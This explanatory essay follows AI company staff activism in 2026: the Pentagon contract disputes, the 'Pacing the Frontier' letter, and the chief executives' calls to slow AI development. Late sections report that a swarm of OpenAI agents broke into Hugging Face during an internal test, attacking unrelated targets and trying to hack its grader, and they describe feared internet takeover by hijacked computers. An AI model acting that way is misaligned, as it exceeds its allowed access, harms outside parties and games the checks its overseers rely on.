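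This case is strong on monitoring. A written ban does little if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the product, and OpenAI's technical controls might reveal misuse that a contract alone would not. The case is weaker on weapons. OpenAI reasoned that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, but a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets for a drone that stays in contact with it. OpenAI also said the contract is tied to today's laws and policies, so later changes could not loosen it, but the published passages give a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

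On 2 March the company announced new language on surveillance. The original clause covered only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Under the new text, the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance with purchased data. This is a substantial improvement, although "intentionally" leaves room for argument about programmes that collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

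OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its models, but it did not publish a clause requiring one. The San Antonio Observer reported that Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army who now runs the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told NBC News he had come to doubt that the provision existed.

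Staff probably deserve some credit for the amendment, which came within three days of the agreement and addressed one of the letter's two demands. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed it to a widespread backlash, of which 93 employees were a small part, and reported that Altman approached the Pentagon about the change. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. The weapons clause did not change. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since 2024, resigned over the deal and said both issues had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

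The leaders did not put aside their differences either. Nolan reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and some of Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power.

### Jeff Dean and the court brief

At Google, Turner doubted that signatures would work. The company had already ignored a large petition about its contracts with immigration agencies, and he thought it would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. A few people who were very hard to replace might have more influence. The obvious candidate was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and joint leader of its Gemini models. Dean is an executive, but much of his influence came from his reputation as an engineer. He had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous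 weapons, and in February he had posted that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026).

Turner wrote a petition to Dean so that Dean would feel he had colleagues behind him. To find signatories, he posted about the dispute in a DeepMind discussion channel and noted which of the 125 or more people reacted with a heart. He then contacted them privately, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising openly in its large channels. According to Firstpost, the petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed Anthropic's two lines. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported more than 100 signatories, and Turner says the number reached about 250 within a day or two.

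Anthropic sued the government on 9 March in two courts. Within hours, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Dean was among the signatories, who acted in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. Because they were defending a competitor, it was hard to accuse them of commercial motives. Microsoft also filed a brief, but Google did not, although Turner sent its lawyers several memos urging it to.

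The brief seems to have affected the Pentagon more than Google. On 18 March The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. A former official said the employees' signatures had added to those concerns. Turner takes some credit because he recruited Dean and eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind. He is describing his own campaign, but the newspaper's sources support the main point.

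The hesitation may also have hurt the signatories' cause. If officials feared Google would back out again, Google had a reason to reassure them by accepting terms that left it no way to object.

Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language that Google could offer as an alternative. He proposed a review body, appointed by the chief scientist, that would advise on military contracts. Executives could overrule it but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. In April, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

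### Google's contract

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified military work. According to The Irish Times, two-fifths of them worked in the AI division, a similar share worked in Google Cloud, and about two-thirds gave their names. They argued that Google could not see what the military did with its models on classified networks, because those networks are cut off from the internet. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarised their case by saying that the only safeguard would be "trust us".

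More than 20 of the signatories were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Directors at Google are managers rather than board members, but the vice presidents count as executives. The Maven letter succeeded with no reported executive signatures.

News of a deal broke that night, and Google confirmed it the next day. The signatories were almost certainly too late, since Google and the Pentagon must have settled most of the terms before the letter came out. The contract is not public, so the table uses the wording The Information reported, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* and elsewhere.

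| Subject | What staff asked for in February | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No killing without human oversight | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
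| Safety systems | Not mentioned | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Power to object | Leaders refuse permission in advance | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it | No right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |

Google's wording on weapons is closer than OpenAI's to what the staff demanded, because it does not depend on what existing law requires. But "should not" is only an expectation, and Google gave up any right to veto lawful decisions. Turner concluded that the limits do not bind the Pentagon. The clause on safety systems matters more in practice, because a company that must adjust its filters on request cannot rely on them to enforce the other limits.

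In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company supported work such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation. The spokesperson said that providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible approach, and that Google still believed AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar language, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company that refused risked being treated as Anthropic had been.

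The fear of retaliation was reasonable and explains why Google signed some kind of agreement, but not why it got weaker control over its safety systems than OpenAI had obtained two months earlier. Google had already shown it could turn down a particular weapons project by leaving a drone-swarm contest in February after an ethics review. But an agreement for general access gives Google's reviewers much less to examine, because they may never learn what the military is using the model for.

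Few people left over the deal. Turner resigned and knew of one other resignation, by René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". DeepMind's London staff pursued their objections through the union campaign that followed in May.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two legal powers against it. In August a federal judge in northern California found one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and did not consider Anthropic's products a meaningful threat to national security.

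On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The employees had supported both lawsuits. One succeeded and the other failed, so the results don't show whether the employees' brief influenced either court.

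### A refusal, a reputation and a list of names

Amodei's refusal had the clearest effect. Anthropic's two limits stayed in place because he had the authority to keep them and was willing to accept the consequences. His refusal also gave staff at other companies a specific standard to demand, and Altman felt the need to say that OpenAI shared it. But it did not keep AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies.

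It is harder to show that the mass letters achieved anything beyond contributing to OpenAI's surveillance amendment. They may also have attracted few new signatories at DeepMind. About 200 of its staff had signed the 2024 letter against military work. Some 250 people from DeepMind and Google's research division signed the petition to Dean, and two-fifths of the April signatories would be about 240. These may largely be the same employees, whom Google's managers already knew to be unhappy.

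Dean's public support probably had more effect than any other staff signature, since it drew press attention to the brief and apparently worried Pentagon officials. It might have delayed Google's deal by several weeks. As far as outsiders can tell, he did not threaten to leave. Turner infers this from the contract, which he thinks would have contained at least some binding limits if Dean had insisted. That inference is shaky, because Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms, in which case Google would have had to abandon the deal or accept the Pentagon's terms.

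He preferred to rely on one person because executives could break up a group. If several senior researchers threatened to leave, Google could offer some of them $15 million each to stay, and the others would lose their nerve. But the plan had no fallback once Dean declined to lead it.

The fall in Google's shares when Dean left gives some evidence of what losing him earlier would have cost the company. He left on 5 August, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate scientific experiments (Ramesh, 2026, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). The shares fell by as much as 5% during the day, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕*. Three other leading scientists went with him and Google reorganised its AI leadership at the same time, so the fall does not measure Dean's value alone. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is investing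 in the start-up, which suggests a friendly parting. Turner praised Dean for honouring his weapons pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon, whose contract with Google was by then more than three months old.

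## The Pacing the Frontier letter, July 2026

In February and April 2026, AI company staff had asked their employers to resist the US government. On 28 July, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to prepare the means to slow AI development in case the world ever needs them. Staff of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a few smaller AI developers signed it, as did executives who direct much of the companies' research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it the same day. Because staff, executives and two of the companies all supported the letter, it is unusually hard to tell who influenced whom.

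### What prompted the letter

The signatories worried mainly about the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over designing and training their successors, each generation could build the next faster than people can check it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warned about it on 4 June and, according to Axios, became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

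On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

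The break-in probably did more to attract signatures than to shape the text. A week is very little time to draft a statement, agree on its wording across rival companies and collect more than 1,100 names, though it is unclear when drafting began. The letter doesn't mention the break-in, and neither do most of the signatories who added personal comments. Of the 70 comments in the first-day copy by akrolsmir, only one, by a data engineer at Meta, names Hugging Face. The letter's argument is much closer to the one Anthropic made in June.

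The US government had also started to control the release of new models. Nolan describes two months in which it restricted some systems and cleared others with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So government decisions already affected how fast the companies could release models, and the companies had a business reason to want those decisions to be more predictable.

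### What the letter asks for

The letter has three short paragraphs. In the first, the signatories write that AI could do great good but that this is "not guaranteed". They add that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. In the second, they write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. In the third, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

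"Pacing the Frontier" does not ask any company to slow down now. It sets no date or capability level at which a slowdown should begin, and it does not say what the tools are. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, pointed out that it offered neither a specific intervention nor evidence that would convince lawmakers, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Anthropic's June statement describes the tools in more detail. They would have to let developers confirm that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied one method that might help. If a developer reports enough detail about how it ran a model, someone else can reproduce the model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check whether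 the results matched, but this would not reveal undeclared computers.

The signatories had several reasons for turning to a government. A company can't make its foreign competitors slow down, and even an agreement among American companies might be illegal, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both mentioned antitrust when explaining why they signed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, which the letter doesn't ask them to do.

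### How the wording widened support

In thezvi's view, three choices made the letter easier to sign. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. People could therefore sign without believing that it was time to slow down or that AI might kill everyone.

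The personal comments show that people who agreed to this wording had very different views. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing OpenAI for misaligned models, thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

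Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of Google also signed. Both had signed the 2023 letter calling for an immediate six-month pause, which no leader of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind would sign. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist joined them this time only because the new letter called for much less.

Everyone who signed the letter endorsed its claim that AI development might outrun human control, and its request that the US government prepare for that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that a signature did not mean agreement, which is right about the details. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, for example, wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research was the right target. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to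 did not want a pause. Some signatories did want a slowdown, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", but the list does not show how many agreed with him.

### The names on the first day

The copy that akrolsmir made on 28 July contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave a name and 267, or 23.5%, were anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | Share of the list |
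| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% |

Nearly half the signatories came from Anthropic, whose leaders had called for much the same thing in June. The 18 others included staff of Thinking Machines and Inherent, a London start-up, as well as a few people at larger companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. According to thezvi, Musk's xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

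About a third of Google's signatories withheld their names, compared with about a fifth of everyone else. Google's staff may have felt less safe because of the company's recent disputes with employees over military work. Google had also not endorsed the letter, but that may be a weaker explanation, because neither had Meta, whose staff were no more likely than average to stay anonymous.

In February, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees signed the letter on military AI within two days. The July letter had about a third as many signatories from Google and more than three times as many from OpenAI. The February letter was about contracts that Google itself might sign, which affected staff well beyond its AI researchers. The break-in and OpenAI's own part in the letter may both have encouraged its staff to sign in July.

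The number of signatories kept rising, but slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* showed 1,171 on its website on 29 July, and thezvi counted 1,224 later that day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290, and Willison found 1,324 on 2 August, only 190 (17%) more than on the first day. Most of the support therefore came before the public had heard of the letter. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that Bloomberg was the first to report that the letter was circulating.

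### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who signed date from the evening of 28 July. His counts of signatories are up to 6% higher than those in akrolsmir's copy, which makes little difference. They may be higher because more people had signed by then or because his searches of the letter's website also found company names in the comments.

The headcounts, which he took from LinkedIn, matter much more. LinkedIn can count contractors, people who have left without updating their profiles and people who never worked at the company, and it misses employees without a profile. Using the headcount from the March press reports more than doubles OpenAI's share, to 7.8%. But OpenAI had probably grown by July, so 7.8% is likely too high. With 6,000 employees, for example, the share would be 5.8%.

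| Company | Signatories | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's share | Alternative headcount | Resulting share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 2,392, if LinkedIn overstates it as much as OpenAI's | 22.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4,500, from press reports in March | 7.8% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219, for DeepMind only | 1.9% | 187,000, for all of Google in mid-2025 | 0.1% |

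Correcting only OpenAI's headcount would be misleading. On Trask's figures, Anthropic's staff were nearly three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. With 4,500 employees at OpenAI and the LinkedIn number for Anthropic, they were only 1.3 times as likely. But LinkedIn may overstate Anthropic's headcount too. It shows 2.3 times as many people at OpenAI as the press reports did. If it overstated Anthropic's staff by the same factor, Anthropic would have about 2,400 employees, almost 23% of them would have signed, and the gap between the two companies would be as wide as on Trask's figures. There is no particular reason to think the factor is the same, but the calculation shows that the comparison depends on Anthropic's headcount, which nobody outside the company knows well.

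LinkedIn may overstate DeepMind's size as well, which would partly offset Trask's inclusion of signatories from the rest of Google. About one in a thousand Google employees signed. Meta also employs tens of thousands of people, so its 62 signatories were a tiny fraction of its workforce, although they included several of its most senior AI researchers.

Even the highest of these estimates is far below the 97% of OpenAI staff who signed the letter to bring Altman back. But OpenAI's share is at least comparable with the 5% or 6% of Google staff who signed the letter against Project Maven, and Anthropic's is probably higher.

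### Job titles

Research scientists and engineers dominate the list, but it also includes recruiters, salespeople, a labour economist, an associate general counsel at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. Concern about the pace of AI therefore extended beyond safety teams and the people who build models. It would be unwise to conclude much more about the signatories' roles, because hundreds of those named gave an employer but no job title.

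The titles can also mislead. Nicholas Joseph is listed, like many of his Anthropic colleagues, as "Member of Technical Staff", but he says in his comment that he leads pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. Toby Scales is a chief information security officer at Google Cloud, but only for media and entertainment. At least one signatory, Ben Buchanan, was a consultant to Anthropic. Another appears only as Roon, the name he uses online. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

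William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 as former OpenAI employees who wanted AI companies to tolerate criticism. They signed this letter as Anthropic employees, alongside their chief executive.

### Executives who signed and chief executives who did not

At least 15 executives signed on the first day, a little over 1% of the list. Five were Anthropic co-founders: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who now works at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The executives from Google were Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety. Those from Meta were Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division,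 and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research. The other three led small companies or research at them.

Amodei was the only chief executive of a large frontier lab to sign. Altman, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Altman and Hassabis had signed an earlier joint letter with Amodei, which asked Congress for safeguards on orders of synthetic DNA. Neither opposed the idea of pacing. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, on the day the letter appeared, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed an American standards body to test frontier models before release. Either man may have preferred to make his own proposal, or to leave his company more room to object to whatever the government designed.

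Altman also told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios first attributed this help to OpenAI and then, in *AI's manifesto war* (2026), to OpenAI researchers. Researchers might have acted on their own initiative, while a contribution from the company would mean that its leaders had approved the request before most people saw it. Nate Soares of MIRI guessed that every company's communications team had fought over the text.

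OpenAI gave a cautious endorsement, saying in a post quoted by Rooprai of Reuters that pacing might be needed "at some point in the future". Anthropic supported the petition more directly and noted that its chief executive had signed. Google did not immediately answer reporters' questions, and Meta declined to comment.

### A divided Meta

On the day the letter came out, Zuckerberg published an article in the Wall Street Journal with a very different emphasis. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarises his argument that the main question is who will have access to superintelligence and that safety should rest on a balance of power. According to 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, he began by attacking other AI developers for their talk of doom. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer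 version on Meta's website, Zuckerberg wrote that he did not understand why people who expected AI to remove much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it.

Zhao, Zuckerberg's chief scientist, wrote in a comment on the letter that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". He expected "unprecedented social and safety risks" from systems the labs were very close to building. There is no sign that Zuckerberg was answering the letter or that either man planned the coincidence.

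Zhao stressed the danger of the technology, while Zuckerberg stressed the danger of letting a few people control it. These positions do not strictly contradict each other. Zuckerberg accepted that advanced AI carried significant risks and wanted governments to coordinate on the biological ones, and Zhao could favour both wide access to AI and a way to slow it down. But given their difference in emphasis, the signatures of Zhao and Meta's 61 other signatories were good evidence of their own beliefs but a poor guide to what Meta would do.

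### Too weak, or too convenient?

Soares reviewed the letter clause by clause and thought it was progress but still played down the danger. He compared the opening to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether their bridge's chance of collapse is below 20% or above 90%. Nobody would accept a statement from them that the bridge could bring much better commutes but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks", which a politician could take to mean today's security problems and a signatory could take to mean the end of humanity. He thought security measures and oversight would be useless once machines were rapidly improving themselves. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

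In his post, thezvi agreed that the opening was weak and that people ought to be able to say "stop" if they also say "may". But he thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had said "stop". He wrote that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and worth it. He also defended the mention of security and oversight, because a measure can be necessary without being sufficient.

Much of this disagreement is about the letter's purpose. If it was meant to tell the public how worried the signatories were, Soares is right that it failed, and some of their own comments are far more frank. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". If it was meant to show Washington that people at rival companies would accept the same first step, thezvi has the better argument. But an official could answer such a mild request with a mild programme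 and consider the matter settled.

Other critics suspected that the letter served the companies' interests, and feared regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The leading companies could gain if a government controlled the pace, because an agreed slowdown would preserve their lead. These companies had reason to worry about that lead in July, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached the frontier. The day before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that helped Chinese developers.

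On the other hand, limits on frontier development would fall first on the signatories' own employers, and staff who own shares could lose money if growth slowed. Many signatories were also rivals, with different interests in any particular rule. Some signatories shared the critics' fear. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many slowdown proposals would put AI in a few hands, but he signed because he expected a mechanism invented during a crisis to be worse.

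The charge of regulatory capture is hard to prove or dismiss because the signatories proposed no rules. Letting the leading companies decide who counted as safe would be capture, but it would be difficult to say the same of a system that limited every developer above the same level of computing power and used independent inspectors. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if the rules covered only public models, companies could keep their most advanced systems private, where fewer people could examine them.

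### Did staff move their leaders?

One interpretation is that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter under pressure from more than a thousand employees. Most of the employees who signed did so before either company publicly supported them, which fits this interpretation. OpenAI's tone had also changed. Altman, whom Axios described as a leading proponent of acceleration, was talking about slowing down in the week of the letter. But he attributed his change of mind to the break-in, and OpenAI had helped word the letter.

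On the other reading, leaders and staff jointly asked for government help that they all wanted. This is almost certainly right for Anthropic. The company had published the argument eight weeks earlier, and its chief executive and four other co-founders signed. The evidence for OpenAI is more mixed. Researchers may have brought the idea to executives, who found it suited them, but there is no public sign that any executive resisted it. Staff at Google and Meta had the most reason to press reluctant leaders, and neither company had endorsed the letter by the next day.

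The letter is also a poor test of staff influence, because the signatories asked their employers for nothing and did not threaten to leave. Some had wanted more, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who commented that companies should first be more open about how they train their most advanced models and use them internally. If the letter had included that demand, outsiders could have seen which companies met it.

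The staff signatures may have helped the executives more than they threatened them. Altman was already discussing pacing with the White House, but when a chief executive warns about his own product, people may suspect him of advertising it. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians still seemed to think the companies' claims about AI might be marketing. The same warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when it comes from hundreds of engineers, some of them visibly frightened.

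People at each company could also see from the list what their rivals thought. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in the United States and China know that the others also want to slow down. In February, staff could reveal only their own views to one another. This time the heads of research at OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, so each could see that the other accepted the case for preparing, though neither had promised to slow down if the other did.

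Readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether the letter would affect Washington. One argued that staff letters work when they pressure managers, as in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, and that the US government did not want to give international bodies a say over a key military technology. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, answered that policymakers often don't know what is important and that credible public signals "give them cover" to act. By 2 August, according to Axios, the administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models. The letter had described such work as "already underway", so its signatories could not take credit for it.

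## A resignation, the chief executives' statements and three dismissals, September and October 2026

In July, *Pacing the Frontier* had asked only for the means to slow AI development. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI business were saying that development should slow. In the weeks between, OpenAI suspended some of its training, outside investigators published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and a researcher left Anthropic in protest. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, by their account, had coined the term "pacing".

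### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed the July letter. On Monday 7 September he announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him on both employers: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of just carrying on with their work.

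Losing Coxon did Anthropic little harm, but two of his colleagues took the unusual step of backing him in public while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said he was speaking only for himself and wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

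Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, Anthropic's leaders already believed most of what Coxon was telling them, and his resignation would have had to have its effect mainly by influencing people outside the company.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session so that it could act on AI. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and legislators saw a political advantage in the issue. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been pushing for a compulsory pause before Coxon resigned. Most of the activity in Congress produced no results at first. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) said that congressional leaders agreed something should be done but had no firm plans.

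### Nine hours on 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. in Washington, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. An hour later Musk, whose company xAI had been absent from the July letter, posted "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, whom Berkowitz describes as DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

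Musk, Altman and Hassabis had not signed the July letter, but they now endorsed Amodei's stronger position, that companies should start slowing down. His definition of pacing was still fairly mild. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which makes them worth studying. He thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

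Amodei said two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

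Neither reason involves pressure from staff. Amodei did take his slogan from the July letter, and linked to it. He also wrote that he had grappled with AI's risks and benefits "along with my co-founders and employees", but he did not say they had changed his mind. This is only weak evidence that staff had no effect, because a chief executive would not much want to credit a man who had just called his company irresponsible.

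### One commitment and two proposals

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give a team of independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explained that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

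This is a sensible place to begin, because no company will slow down in return for a rival's promise that it cannot check. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press's round-up of the leaders' statements, names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having made the commitment, so Musk and Hassabis had apparently only expressed agreement.

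The second step was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to make this possible. Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety.

In the third step, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought they could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He accepted that American companies could not slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese developers overtake them.

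### Washington's response

President Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September. When reporters asked him about the slowdown on 13 September, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called the whole thing "a hoax". On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

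David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, had a better argument. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Otherwise, he argued, people would know that they were after regulatory capture or playing election-season politics. He added that their motives could not be purely altruistic, because they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

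Sacks was right about part of the plan, because a company needs no permission to admit evaluators or suspend a risky training run, as Altman had partly conceded. But Sacks did not answer the July signatories' point that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

Other critics thought the companies should have less say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing made the dangers worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. One can make this criticism without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

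An executive order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. By 5 October, a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had been given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Its report should be due around the end of January 2027. A report would still fall short of the technical tools that the July signatories wanted.

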